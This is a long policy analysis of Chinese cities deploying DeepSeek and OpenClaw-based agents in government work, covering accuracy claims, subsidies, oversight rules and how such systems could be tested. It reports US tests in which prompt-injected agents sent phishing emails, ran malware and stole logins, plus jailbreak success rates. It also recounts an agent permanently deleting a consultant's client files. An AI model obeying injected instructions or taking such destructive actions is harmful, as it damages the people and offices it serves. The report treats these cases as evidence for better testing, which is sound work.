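| Guangzhou, 2025: 97% of calls directed correctly | City government | Not given | Not given |
| Futian, 2026: requests dispatched with 82% accuracy | Shenzhen newspaper, without a named source | Not given | Not given |

Format accuracy concerns a document's appearance, so a penalty notice with the right headings, font and numbering can still fine the wrong company. Xinhua also reports that the system reduced errors to below 5 per cent, but this may be the same result restated, since accuracy above 95 per cent means an error rate below 5 per cent.

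The 90 per cent saving in review time could be a real benefit, but staff can also save time by checking less carefully. The district would need to know whether reviewers still caught as many mistakes, and to count any time spent later on correcting documents that had gone out with errors.

The improvement from 70 to 95 per cent is more informative because it includes a starting figure. Xinhua describes it as accuracy in "handling" public requests, while Sixth Tone describes it as accuracy in categorising them. Sorting a complaint about a broken lift under "housing" is useful, but it does not mean the lift gets repaired. Neither outlet explains whether the 70 per cent referred to human staff or older software, or whether the district tested both methods on the same requests.

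Futian could compare the old and new methods fairly without much work. It could take a thousand recent requests that nobody had used to set up the system, have two experienced employees sort each one independently, and settle any disagreements. It could then check each method's results against those answers.

Much of the drop in Guangzhou's hotline waiting time may be due to something other than DeepSeek. Jiang and colleagues report that the city had upgraded the hotline with DeepSeek "and other new technologies", and waiting times also depend on how many people call and how many staff are working. To isolate DeepSeek's effect, the city could have randomly assigned calls to the old and new systems during the same weeks.

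Officials in Linyi, a city in Shandong, added DeepSeek to their digital government system, particularly for financial uses. One of these, "Yimeng Insight", combines data about companies into credit profiles. Xinhua reports that it has profiled more than 14,000 businesses and helped with loan approvals worth 3.66 billion yuan. These figures measure how much the system has been used. They don't show how many borrowers defaulted, which a bank would want to know, or whether the profiles were correct, which would matter to a rejected business.

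### Futian's figures a year later

In June 2026, *Shenzhen Special Zone Daily* reported less favourable figures from Futian. The district's AI dispatched 89 per cent of residents' requests automatically, with 82 per cent accuracy. Previously, four employees had dispatched more than 200 requests a day by hand, on working days only.

If the accuracy figure applies to the requests that the AI dispatches, it would dispatch about 178 out of every 200 and send roughly 32 to the wrong place. At the 95 per cent accuracy reported in 2025, it would misdirect only about nine. Choosing the right department may be harder than choosing a category, so the system had not necessarily become worse. But an official who planned staffing around the earlier figure could have badly underestimated the number of mistakes to correct.

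It is also unclear whether 82 per cent is good, because the newspaper does not give the four employees' error rate. They made mistakes too, and they did not work at weekends. If they used to send a quarter of the requests to the wrong department, the AI has improved both speed and accuracy.

The newspaper also reported a "precise response rate" of about 94 per cent for Fuxiaoyi, Futian's online assistant. This could be the share of answers that were correct, or only the share of questions that the assistant matched to an entry in its database. Under the second definition, a wrong answer could count as precise if the database entry was out of date.

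Reported time savings depend heavily on how long the work is said to have taken before AI. One of Futian's tools groups residents' complaints, analyses them and writes a report. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) said in March that the old process took up to a month. In June, the Shenzhen newspaper said it took several weeks, while Song and colleagues gave about two weeks for the data processing. These accounts may cover slightly different parts of the job, but the choice of starting figure alone can double the apparent gain.

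Song and colleagues also report that when Futian followed up on residents' requests, the share of satisfied people rose from 48 per cent to about 70 per cent. The district had completed 100 per cent of its cases on time, so many people were unhappy with cases that counted as finished. Satisfaction therefore measures something that the district's speed figures don't. It is an imperfect measure, since a correct refusal can annoy an applicant, and changes other than AI may have contributed to the increase.

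### Errors and outside checks

By late March 2025, Thome had found no widespread reports of outages or failures in the government services that used DeepSeek. This was mildly reassuring, because people would probably have noticed if the new systems had disabled hotlines in several large cities.

It reveals much less about ordinary mistakes. A resident given the wrong income limit for a benefit may never find out, or may blame the office rather than the model. Most of the systems had also been running for only a few weeks.

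In February 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences were already listing accuracy, data security and system vulnerabilities among the challenges of using AI in government. They wanted governments to confirm that a service needed AI, weigh the cost, protect data and set up strict oversight. A month later, Wu Shenkuo of the Internet Society of China warned about over-reliance on AI in Xinhua's report and called for a careful assessment of fairness.

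Outside researchers can put questions to a public chatbot or download R1, as the Chinese teams that found sensitive material and endless reasoning in its output presumably did. But they cannot examine a penalty-drafting tool without the district's help, because they need the case files, the model's drafts and the documents that officials signed. The district already has all three, and it could remove the names and let a university compare them for a few hundred cases.

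### The American tests of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, the US government published the results of its own evaluation in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

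In the test most relevant to public offices, CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks and exposed them to malicious instructions designed to divert them. Agents using R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to obey these instructions as agents using leading American models. In the simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. NIST's summary includes the ratio but not the underlying rates, which could be, for example, 12 and 1 per cent or 60 and 5 per cent.

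CAISI also tried a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards. With this technique, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

These results come from a rival government with an interest in the outcome. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced them by claiming that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI chose the models, the attacks and the comparisons. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as US models. The US government regards this as a defect, whereas China's content rules penalise models that depart from official positions.

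The security findings deserve more weight than the politics around them because anyone with enough computing power can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the attacks. CAICT's tests of 15 Chinese coding models, two of them from DeepSeek, support the findings, as those models also often failed against advanced attacks. But the American results are more than a year old, and CAISI did not test a Chinese city's installation, which might add filters or withhold the tools an agent would need to cause damage.

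The evaluation was not yet public when cities adopted R1 in February 2025, but a city that planned to build an agent in 2026 could have used it.

### Guardians for AI employees

Futian wrote rules for its AI employees before R1 was released. In September 2024, it issued interim measures for "robots" that assist with government work, and it later added detailed rules and guidance on managing large models safely.

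During the consultation on what was apparently an earlier version of these measures, a resident named Li asked whether robot employees would lower the quality of service. The district's human resources bureau replied that each department would regularly assess the quality of its robots' work and use the result to decide whether to keep them. Another resident worried about robots getting out of control, and the bureau promised to limit what they could do, monitor them for abnormal behaviour and provide an emergency stop or safe mode.

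This is better than Shenzhen's scenario list, where none of the 50 entries has a condition for withdrawing a system. But the bureau's reply sets no minimum score, and the department that uses the robot also assesses it.

Every AI employee also has a human "guardian" from the permanent staff. According to Sixth Tone, Futian official Gao Zeng said the guardian supervises the system and is accountable if something goes wrong. This gives the guardian a strong reason to pay attention. It works less well if the system produces more than one person can read, because the guardian is then blamed for mistakes that nobody had time to catch. Futian could find out whether this is happening by recording how many outputs each guardian checks and how many they change.

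### Five days in March 2026

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, created OpenClaw and released it in November 2025. Users give it instructions in a chat app, and it books flights, sorts email or manages files. Because its logo is a red lobster, people in China called installing it "raising lobsters".

The first official warning came on 5 February 2026, before the government launch, when MIIT's vulnerability database warned of "relatively high security risks" in some versions of the software, as AI Safety in China reports. Interest kept growing, and by early March hundreds of people were queuing outside a Shenzhen technology shop for help installing it.

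On 7 March, Longgang released a draft support package for OpenClaw and one-person companies that use AI in place of staff. Futian launched AI Digital Employee 2.0 that weekend, as China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026) reports. A high-tech district in Wuxi followed on 9 March with 12 proposals and support of up to 5 million yuan.

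On 11 March, the central government warned state-run companies and agencies against installing OpenClaw on office computers, according to a Bloomberg report that cites people familiar with the matter and appears in The Star's *China’s OpenClaw frenzy tests Xi’s approach to regulate AI*. Later that month, The Wire China described the measure as a ban on employees deploying the software. The exact wording would matter to Futian because a warning, unlike a ban, leaves a department some discretion, but the reports do not include the text.

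Futian may have fallen outside the restriction in either case. Its system, DinTal Claw, is a localised version of OpenClaw that runs on the government's own network rather than only on an employee's computer. Xiao Yanghua, chief scientist of the contractor, Shenzhen Aquaintelling Technology, told China Daily that the system was secure and used the existing cloud protection. Xiao also teaches at Fudan University, but the assurance came from the product's supplier, and the article mentions no outside test.

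China Policy's *China’s OpenClaw boom* concluded that the central authorities seemed to be quietly allowing local experiments while staying cautious about security. They had not yet issued a unified policy. The October 2025 guidelines had encouraged departments to explore agents, so Futian could cite national support for using agents, though not for using OpenClaw specifically.

### What the subsidies rewarded

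Longgang's draft offered subsidies to platforms that installed OpenClaw free of charge, and up to 2 million yuan to companies that contributed important code or built certain applications. "Digital employee" vouchers would cover up to 40 per cent of what a company spent on an OpenClaw system, capped at 2 million yuan a year. The district would also open anonymised public data on transport, healthcare and city governance.

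The draft includes government work among the fields eligible for a yearly demonstration award of up to 1 million yuan. It asks for projects that are innovative and work well. The listed criteria do not include a safety test, though officials could add one when they choose the winners.

Leaving this out was risky because the subsidies would bring in users with little experience of agents. A large bank can employ people to restrict what the software can access, but a one-person company with a free installation probably cannot. If that company does work for a permit office, its weak settings can put the office at risk too.

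### Why an agent needs different tests

A person can ignore a chatbot's text, but an agent may act before anyone reads its output. Tiezhen Wang of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told The Wire China that a language model always has a small chance of choosing the wrong answer, and that OpenClaw "will turn these wrong words into action".

A consultant in Shanghai, surnamed Luo, asked QClaw, a Tencent tool for running OpenClaw, to organise some files into two folders. QClaw permanently deleted dozens of documents, including reports for clients.

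To catch such a fault, testers have to look at the files as well as the agent's replies. They could give the agent a copy of an office's folders, try several slightly vague instructions to tidy them, and compare the folders before and after. They should repeat each instruction many times, since an agent can take different steps on each attempt.

Small error rates also add up over a long task. Futian's agent downloads and reviews seven types of document when a business changes its health permit. If it handled each type correctly 98 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, it would get all seven right in about 87 per cent of applications (0.98⁷) and make a mistake in the other 13 per cent. Testers therefore need to score whole applications, even when the score for each document type looks excellent.

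In this case, staff used to do the review by hand, and applicants could wait a full working day for it. The agent now does the review but only gives its opinion to an official, which limits the damage from its mistakes as long as the official really checks. An agent that could also issue the permit would need a much stricter test, even if it used the same model.

A test result holds only for the permissions the agent had during the test. OpenClaw needs broad access to a computer to be useful, and the easiest way to make it safer is to limit that access. A department could let the agent read applications but not delete them, and block it from other applicants' records. Testers would then check whether it breaks those limits, either by accident or through prompt injection.

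Extra software can undo this work. OpenClaw users install plug-ins, or "skills", to let the agent do new jobs. In February 2026, researchers at the cybersecurity company Snyk found critical security problems in 13 per cent of the skills on two popular platforms, according to The Wire China. An office that adds a skill after testing its agent should test the agent again.

Futian's agent may change even without new plug-ins. Xiao told China Daily that it teaches itself, corrects its own mistakes and has a long-term memory, so it does not need repeated development upgrades. Fewer upgrades would mean fewer obvious occasions to retest the agent. If its memory retains a bad shortcut from one case, the agent may use that shortcut in hundreds of later ones. The district would have to repeat its tests on a fixed schedule and be able to restore an earlier version.

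Stopping an agent partway through a task can be hard to do cleanly. If a guardian interrupts it after it has sent 40 of 100 letters, someone has to know which 40 went out and whether the office can take them back. A proper test would interrupt the agent at points like this and check whether staff could fix any resulting problems.

The office also needs to know whether an official or an agent took each action. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer at MIIT, told *Economic Daily* that agents behave so much like people inside a system that ordinary identity checks may fail, and that it is unclear who is responsible when an agent exceeds its authority. If Futian's agent works under an official's account, the log may show that the official approved something they never saw. Testers can check this by having the official and the agent work on the same cases, then asking a colleague to identify who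 took each action using only the log.

### What became of the Futian system and the subsidies?

Futian kept its system after the warnings. The district presented its work at a provincial AI conference in April 2026, and by June it had 43 types of AI employee. This figure is hard to compare with the 70 from 2025 because the district may have merged some assistants or started counting types instead of individual assistants. The June accounts by Song and colleagues and *Shenzhen Special Zone Daily* don't mention OpenClaw, so it is unclear whether the newer version still relied on it.

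Song and colleagues describe several safeguards. Futian uses standard procedures and a "negative list" of things its AI must not do. For health permits and the analysis of residents' requests, the system records important steps and can block them, and a person confirms the result. These are the right kinds of control for an agent. However, Song and colleagues don't report how often the system blocked an action or how often a person rejected its advice, which one would need to know to judge how well the controls work.

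Suppliers have sold the product outside Futian. According to Song and colleagues, AI employees that had been through "real" government work in Futian helped local companies expand to many parts of the country. Futian's experience gives buyers elsewhere decent evidence that the software runs, but no error rate.

The subsidy packages in Longgang and Wuxi were drafts for consultation, and it remains uncertain whether either district adopted its proposals in full or paid any money under them. Qianhai, another part of Shenzhen, had an undated set of support measures for one-person companies that included OpenClaw installation, a list of scenarios for these companies, and up to three months of free trial use.

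### Guidance catches up

Chinese authorities issued safety advice on agents soon after OpenClaw became popular. In late March 2026, the cyberspace authorities published recommended practices for individuals, companies and cloud providers, including human oversight of high-risk actions. CNCERT issued another advisory on 17 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on secure deployment* (2026). The national opinions on agents followed on 8 May.

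On 10 June, the news site Xinhuanet and CAICT published a voluntary guide that ranks the security of AI assistants on five levels. For government use, it calls for keeping data inside the government's systems, a unified login, ideological checks and human review. Assessors are to examine documents and settings, try to break in, and test the security of the assistant's actual work. These methods come closer to an agent test than a list of questions does.

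TC260 circulated a draft guide to the security of AI applications in January 2026. On 1 July it released a guide to deploying and using agents, which covers every stage from the first assessment to removal, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*.

Formal standards have taken longer. In June 2026, the market regulator announced seven national standards on how agents connect to each other, identify themselves and use other software. Zhao Yining (2026) reports in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* that the standards should reduce development costs and make agents' actions traceable. Traceability would help an office investigate a mistake, such as the rejection of a valid application, but would not by itself prevent one.

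The national standards authority approved a project to develop a mandatory standard on agent security in July, so the standard was still only at the planning stage then. CNCERT and the telecoms company China Mobile are among the bodies leading the drafting. According to *People's Posts and Telecommunications*, an industry newspaper, the standard will turn broad safety principles into requirements that testers can check, and it focuses on agents that serve the public. It would probably cover an assistant that residents use, but it might not cover agents that only officials use, such as Futian's health-permit reviewer, even though that agent influences businesses.

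A new national plan for China's digital development up to 2030 could help fill this gap. The legal scholar Zhao Jingwu wrote on 4 December 2026 that the plan calls for risk assessments of AI applications in important fields and for better assessment and filing of agents. Whether a permit office counts as an important field will depend on the detailed rules.

### Timeline

The first uses below are the earliest that governments announced, but other offices may have started sooner without publicity. General standards for generative AI existed before either wave of adoption, but they did not set an error limit for government work or a test for an agent with access to an office's files.

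| | DeepSeek in government | OpenClaw and other agents |
|---|---|---|
| First use | Early February 2025: Longgang installs R1 | 7–8 March 2026: Futian launches its localised OpenClaw |
| First warning | 24 February 2025: Chinese Academy of Sciences researchers describe the risks | 5 February 2026: MIIT's vulnerability database warns about OpenClaw |
| First guidance | 10 October 2025: national guidelines for government models | Late March 2026: recommended practices for users. 10 June 2026: voluntary guide with demands for government use |
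| First applicable standard | 29 February 2024: TC260's general requirements for generative AI. 18 July 2025: the Internet Society of China's voluntary standard for government models | December 2025: voluntary standard on agents' capabilities. July 2026: approval to draft a mandatory security standard |

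## Does opening public offices to AI firms weaken safety testing?

A hypothetical city runs ten AI systems and has tested five of them. It then publishes a scenario list, many firms quickly respond, and a year later it runs forty systems and has tested ten. The number of tested systems has doubled, but the share tested has fallen from half to a quarter, and the number of untested systems has risen from five to thirty.

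Opening offices to firms could weaken testing in two ways. Officials might test less than they otherwise would, or new systems might arrive faster than anyone can test them. There is fairly good evidence that systems arrive too fast, but much weaker evidence that officials test less, because showing this would require comparing similar cities with and without scenario lists, and no such study seems to exist.

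The argument that opening public offices to AI firms weakens safety testing rests on incentives. Officials have adoption targets to meet, and cities compete to adopt first. Firms want an early public customer they can cite when selling to later ones. Finding faults brings no comparable reward, so testing comes late or not at all.

### What officials gain by moving fast

Provincial targets mostly measure openings, users and money. Zhejiang Provincial Government promises at least 150 new scenarios a year and at least 300 billion yuan of investment in its *浙江省加快新场景建设应用 推动科技和产业高质量发展行动方案（2026-2027年）*. In *河南省推动“人工智能+”行动计划（2024—2026年）* (2024), Henan Provincial Government aims for about 100 model cases by the end of 2026 and hopes the work will also produce new standards, but sets no target number for them. Chongqing's municipal government brought the national target of 70 per cent adoption forward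 by a year, to 2026, and added a target of 80 per cent for 2027.

In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan doubts that anyone could measure the national targets. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, thinks the targets matter more as a signal to officials than as numbers. Officials learn from them that the leadership cares about a technology, and that doing almost anything to advance it can bring better performance marks and faster promotion.

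Research on promotions broadly supports this. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) traced policies through 3.7 million Chinese documents from 2004 to 2020. Before 2013, officials who were one standard deviation more innovative than average had about 8 per cent better promotion prospects. After 2013 that advantage disappeared, and officials gained a similar one by complying quickly and thoroughly with central orders.

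These data cover all kinds of policy and end before the AI Plus programme, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. They also suggest that if Beijing demanded test results and used them to compare cities, officials would have the same reason to test AI quickly as they now have to adopt it quickly.

According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), regional leaders are judged on job creation, growth in businesses and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A local AI firm that sells its product to other cities helps with the first three. Being judged on stability gives leaders a reason to avoid faults, mainly those that anger many people at once. Chongqing has gone further by counting its state-owned firms' spending on AI as profit when it assesses their performance, according to GMT8 Press'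 *Chongqing* (2025). Their managers can therefore buy AI without making their results look worse.

Competition between regions adds to the pressure. Lu Xu, a specialist in Chinese law at Lancaster University, told the website Domino Theory that Jiangsu province feels pressure from neighbouring Zhejiang, whose capital is becoming a leader in humanoid robots. Huanqiu's *拼抢新赛道!2026年各地拓展“人工智能+”有何新动向?* (2026) lists some of the claims that regions make as they compete: Beijing had the most registered AI models in the country, and Guangdong had the most specialised AI firms of a type the state favours (147).

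Rivalry may also stop cities from learning from each other. Luo and colleagues found that cities were less likely to copy each other's policies when their leaders were close competitors, with similar ages and careers. If this holds for AI, when one city develops a good way of catching errors, its neighbour may be slow to adopt it.

The Communist Party knows that its officials sometimes chase the wrong results. In February 2026 it began a five-month campaign to teach them a "correct" view of performance, which analysts interpreted as a move away from growth at all costs, according to Chen's *China shifts cadre-appraisal metrics away from pure GDP growth, resetting mindsets*. China's leader, Xi Jinping, acknowledged that many prominent problems remained, as Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported for Xinhua. The campaign could help testing if superiors began to count withdrawing a bad AI system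 as good work. But the Chongqing Municipal Government still included an adoption target in its July 2026 plan.

### Who gains from finding a fault?

A young firm needs its first public customer more when investors are scarce. Sheehan reports that investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Money was easier to find by mid-2026, at least for large developers, several of which had raised capital or were preparing to list their shares. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* (2026) reports that entrepreneurs also benefited during the OpenClaw boom from official metrics that reward practical applications.

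Sheehan writes that the best Chinese start-ups have traditionally avoided government work because of the paperwork. Public offices may therefore attract the firms that most need a reference customer, not necessarily those with the best products.

Finding a fault is much less rewarding. An official who discovers that a new AI assistant wrongly refuses one in twenty benefit claims has to explain why the office bought it, and the supplier may lose the office as a reference. The claimants would gain most from the discovery, but they don't know that anything is wrong.

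Some policies encourage care. Shenzhen's subsidy fund asks firms for third-party test reports, so a firm can earn money by passing a test, but it still has no reason to choose a tester who is likely to find problems. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the NDRC warn departments against "digital formalism", which includes the blind pursuit of technological leadership. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* notes that the State Council also treats wasteful AI investment as a risk. These warnings may discourage useless systems, but a system that is cheap and popular with staff can still get some people's benefits wrong.

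There are therefore reasons to test, but the rewards for speed are larger and more explicit.

### Would cities have adopted AI anyway?

The rush to install DeepSeek came in February 2025, six months before the State Council published its adoption targets and nine months before the national opinions on scenarios, so those documents cannot have caused it. Officials already knew that AI was a priority, since the central government had announced AI Plus in 2024 and scenario lists were even older. But the release of a good, free model better explains why the rush was so sudden.

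Adoption had become very cheap. Huanqiu reported that Lenovo was selling ready-made DeepSeek machines from 50,000 yuan, and that they took a few hours to install. The Carnegie Endowment argues that few provinces could afford to train an advanced model, but that free models let them build local applications at a fraction of the cost.

Low prices can weaken testing even without scenario policy. An office that sees AI as a small purchase may not consider testing it, and testing can add noticeably to the cost. If two employees each spend ten minutes checking the system's answer in each of 1,000 past cases, the work takes 333 hours, or about two months of one person's time. The cost of that time is modest for a large project but noticeable next to the price of a 50,000-yuan machine.

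Some public bodies also adopted AI because others had. The Renmin Zhongke research institute, in *DeepSeek在政务服务应用中的问题与对策*, counted more than 100 public bodies that had connected to DeepSeek and described an attitude of "you adopt it, so I adopt it too". Some places exaggerated their achievements, and others spent heavily on equipment without properly assessing whether they needed it. Trivium China recalls a similar episode with the metaverse, a vision of shared virtual worlds, when Chinese governments issued several policies within a year of Mark Zuckerberg promoting the idea.

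Fashion and incentives are hard to separate, because an official may follow a fashion because superiors notice who hasn't. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the surge in DeepSeek projects partly to provincial authorities' wish to attract investment and look competent, even though many of these authorities were deep in debt.

Some of these announcements probably changed very little. Document drafting was the most common use of DeepSeek in the cities around Shanghai, according to the news site Kankanews, and staff in Wuxi had already built a similar tool with other models. Sheehan cites an assessment in the ChinAI newsletter that adoption by governments and state firms was "shallow, narrow, and slow". If that is right, fewer residents were exposed to untested AI than the press releases suggest, and these projects provided little evidence of how AI fails in serious work.

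Cheap models probably explain the timing of the 2025 wave, and political incentives help explain why so many governments announced projects within weeks. Scenario lists are likely to matter more for specialised tools, such as one that reviews injury claims. A city can download a general model on its own, but a firm needs the office's records, procedures and staff to build a specialised tool.

### Tight budgets and "policy as permission"

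Sheehan presents arguments for and against AI Plus, and leans towards those against. Earlier technology campaigns worked because local governments had money to spend and private investors followed them. By 2025, government revenue had fallen to a projected 19 per cent of GDP, from about 25 per cent in 2015, largely because local governments were earning less from land sales. Some local governments had stopped paying employees and contractors. Investors no longer trusted official enthusiasm after the government had treated technology companies harshly for several years. Fitting AI into an organisation's work is also much harder than connecting a restaurant to a payment app, a typical task in the earlier "Internet Plus" campaign.

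The first argument in favour is that the shortage is less severe in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, so these cities could work out the problems and prove the value of AI before poorer places pay for it. Sheehan also describes "policy as permission", in which a national plan gives enterprising officials political cover to experiment with a little less fear of punishment if they fail.

A tight budget can help testing by slowing adoption, but it can also leave a city with a system but no independent test of it. A supplier may install its product for free in the hope of a later sale, while an independent evaluator has no similar reason to work for free. Poorer cities are more exposed to this problem than Shenzhen, which could afford both the system and the test.

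Permission to fail could also either weaken or strengthen safety testing. An official who does not fear failure may launch a system too soon, but may also be more willing to record its errors and switch it off. Tolerance for failure would encourage testing if superiors excused only officials who had tested a system properly and reported its faults promptly. The State Council has asked for more tolerance without setting that condition.

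### What real use can teach

Supporters of early deployment make a serious argument that a small, careful pilot can be a better test than another thousand questions in a laboratory. Some failures appear only when real people use a system. A laboratory has trouble reproducing a frightened caller with a strong dialect, a badly scanned form, or an official who has stopped reading the AI's advice by late afternoon.

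Delaying an assistant for more testing can also harm residents, who meanwhile wait on the phone for human staff who make mistakes too. If the assistant would halve the number of wrongful refusals, every month of extra testing leaves some people without money they are owed.

The AI agent OpenClaw is a good example of deployment leading to safety work. In March 2026, China had about 85,000 active copies, compared with 48,900 in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Users soon reported that it had deleted documents or failed to follow instructions. By early May, the authorities had issued guidance and national opinions on agents, industry groups had written advice for finance and manufacturing, and several schools had banned the software. A laboratory programme would probably not have produced so much activity in two months.

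Central control makes mistakes easier to correct. Xu told Domino Theory that if a Chinese rule turns out badly, "it's just a rule. We can change it." Beijing can tell every office in the country to stop using a product without waiting for a court case or a vote.

Quick central action works well for obvious failures, but much less well for ones that are hard to notice. OpenClaw's users could see that their files were gone. When someone is wrongly refused a benefit, the mistake can go unnoticed, and then nothing prompts a ban.

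China's long record of policy trials shows how well its government learns from pilots. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) covers 633 trials that central ministries began between 1980 and 2020. Of these, 46.1 per cent never became national policy, so ministries do not simply approve whatever they try.

The trials also made policies look better than they were. In 80.7 per cent of them, the test sites were richer on average than places that did not take part. Local governments spent almost 5 per cent more on the relevant policy area during a trial, but not when the policy went national. The central government did not fully allow for these advantages. A policy was more likely to go national if its test site received a windfall from land sales, even though the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's merits. Most failed trials just stopped spreading without being explicitly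 cancelled, which makes it harder for other places to learn what went wrong.

AI pilots could mislead in the same way if Shenzhen gives them engineers and staff that a county office cannot match.

### When does a deployment count as a test?

A deployment is a test only if it could show that the system isn't good enough. Before a permit office launches an AI reviewer, it needs to record how often its staff wrongly reject applications, as a baseline, and set the error rate at which it will switch the system off. During the trial, it should recheck a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody complained about, and record every error. Someone who neither sold nor chose the system should read the results.

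The sample has to be large enough to detect rare errors. If reviewers check 300 decisions and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1 per cent. (The usual upper limit, with 95 per cent confidence, is three divided by the number of cases checked.) In an office that handles 50,000 applications a year, that would be 500 applications with serious errors.

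The table compares four sets of published rules and promises with these conditions.

| Rules or promises | Baseline | Recorded errors | Stopping rule | Independent reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National guidelines for government models, October 2025 | No | Partly: accuracy monitoring and log audits | No: departments must fix problems | No |
| Shenzhen's subsidy fund, 2025 | No | Partly: test reports, but no count of errors in use | No | Partly: outside testers and expert reviewers, after launch |
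| Beijing lawyers' model contract, 2025 | No | Only if the parties add them | Partly: the client can refuse to accept the work | Partly: experts review the design |
| Futian's promises on "robot" employees | No | Partly: monitoring for abnormal behaviour | Partly: an emergency stop and regular reviews, without a minimum score | No: the department assesses its own robots |

None of the four meets all the conditions, and none calls for a baseline. A department could still meet the conditions voluntarily or write them into a contract.

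The national guidelines would need fairly small changes. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the NDRC could add an error limit and name an outside body to check the figures. The guidelines require departments to report safety incidents, but a small but steady number of wrong answers might never count as an incident. The guidelines also instruct departments to publicise successful uses, but contain no such instruction for failures.

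Beijing Municipal Government's draft plan, *北京市全面深化“一网通办” 推进政务服务数智化发展行动计划（2026—2027年）*, proposes to introduce indicators of service quality and monitor them continuously. If the plan is adopted, an office could, with little extra work, use its figures from before it installs AI as a baseline for those afterwards. The comparison would be useful for safety only if the indicators include wrong decisions as well as speed.

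### Reliable forms and dangerous models

A well-run pilot could make a permit system much more reliable, but it would reveal little about frontier risks, because the applicants want permits and nobody in the office is trying to provoke dangerous behaviour from the AI.

Frontier testing in China seems to be weak for other reasons. Graylin and colleagues report that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter, while regulators focus on controlling information. Several people at the conference argued that American chip restrictions leave laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. This is plausible because thorough tests of a large model use a lot of computing power, though the argument also suits companies that want more chips.

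Another problem is that testers may lack legal authority. Shanghai AI Lab has the skills to evaluate advanced models, but there is little public evidence that it can require companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release, according to Graylin and colleagues. These problems would remain even if every Chinese city withdrew its scenario list.

Opening public offices to AI firms could affect frontier testing indirectly. Sales to cities bring in money that a developer could spend on safety research, but the work on hotlines and permit systems also takes up its engineers' time. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The clearer danger is that cities give these models more tasks and more access to government databases while the frontier tests stay the same.

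### Comparing cities with and without lists

A simple comparison of cities would be misleading, because those that publish scenario lists tend to differ in other ways from those that don't. Shenzhen, for example, has more money, more AI firms and probably more people who can test a model.

Researchers could instead use the fact that cities published their first lists at different times. They could track each city's government AI contracts before and after its first list, and compare them with contracts over the same months in cities that had not yet published one. This would remove much of the effect of cheap models, because all the cities could download DeepSeek's R1 on the same day. Luo and colleagues used a similar method and found that after an official left office, other places' adoption of that official's policies fell by about 40 per cent.

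Researchers could measure the share of contracts with an error limit. If lists reduced that share from 30 to 20 per cent, researchers would need about 290 contracts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. In practice they would need more, because contracts from the same city tend to resemble each other.

An outside team would have to run the same cases through systems in both groups of cities and count the errors itself. Counting the errors that cities report would not work, because a city that tests more will also find more errors.

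A city such as Shenzhen could also run an experiment by drawing lots to decide which tasks appear in the first instalment of its list. Evaluators could then compare testing in the offices that opened early with testing in those still waiting. If both groups tested equally well, the case against scenario lists would be much weaker. If testing was worse only where a firm was rushing to meet a subsidy deadline, Shenzhen could keep the list and change the deadline.

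## How do Western regulatory sandboxes work?

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which a regulator supervises a firm as it tests a product, and may relax or clarify the rules for that product. The firm usually has to find its own users, whereas a Chinese city that opens a scenario gives an AI firm a customer.

### From finance to AI

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. Start-ups with a new payment app or savings product needed a licence to serve even a handful of customers, but few investors would pay for a licence before anyone had tried the product. The FCA let selected firms test their products for a short time with a limited number of customers. Depending on the case, it granted a restricted licence, explained how the rules applied, waived one of its own rules, or promised not to take enforcement action if the firm kept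 to the agreed terms. In the first year it accepted 50 of 146 applications.

A waiver changes what a firm is allowed to do, which can expose customers to more risk, and in return the regulator supervises the test. Advice leaves the rules unchanged, and its main danger is that the firm or its customers may mistake a series of friendly meetings for official approval.

Later sandboxes offer the two in very different proportions. Some also give firms access to data, computing power or a technical test environment, as the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* explains. By February 2025, a research group had identified more than 60 sandboxes worldwide for AI, data and technology.

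The share of applications to the FCA's sandbox and advice service that involved AI also rose, from 31 per cent in 2025 to 37 per cent, according to the FCA's *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026). Almost two thirds of the proposals included something for ordinary consumers.

### One firm in an EU sandbox

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include many that help decide who gets public benefits, who gets a job interview or whom the police investigate. Suppose a start-up has built software that reads claims for a disability allowance and advises officials whether to pay.

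The start-up applies to the national authority that runs the sandbox. Only providers can apply, meaning those who develop a system or have it developed under their own name. A city that wants to use the software can join as a partner, according to eSam's *AI-regulatorisk sandlåda* (2026), the final report of a Swedish pilot.

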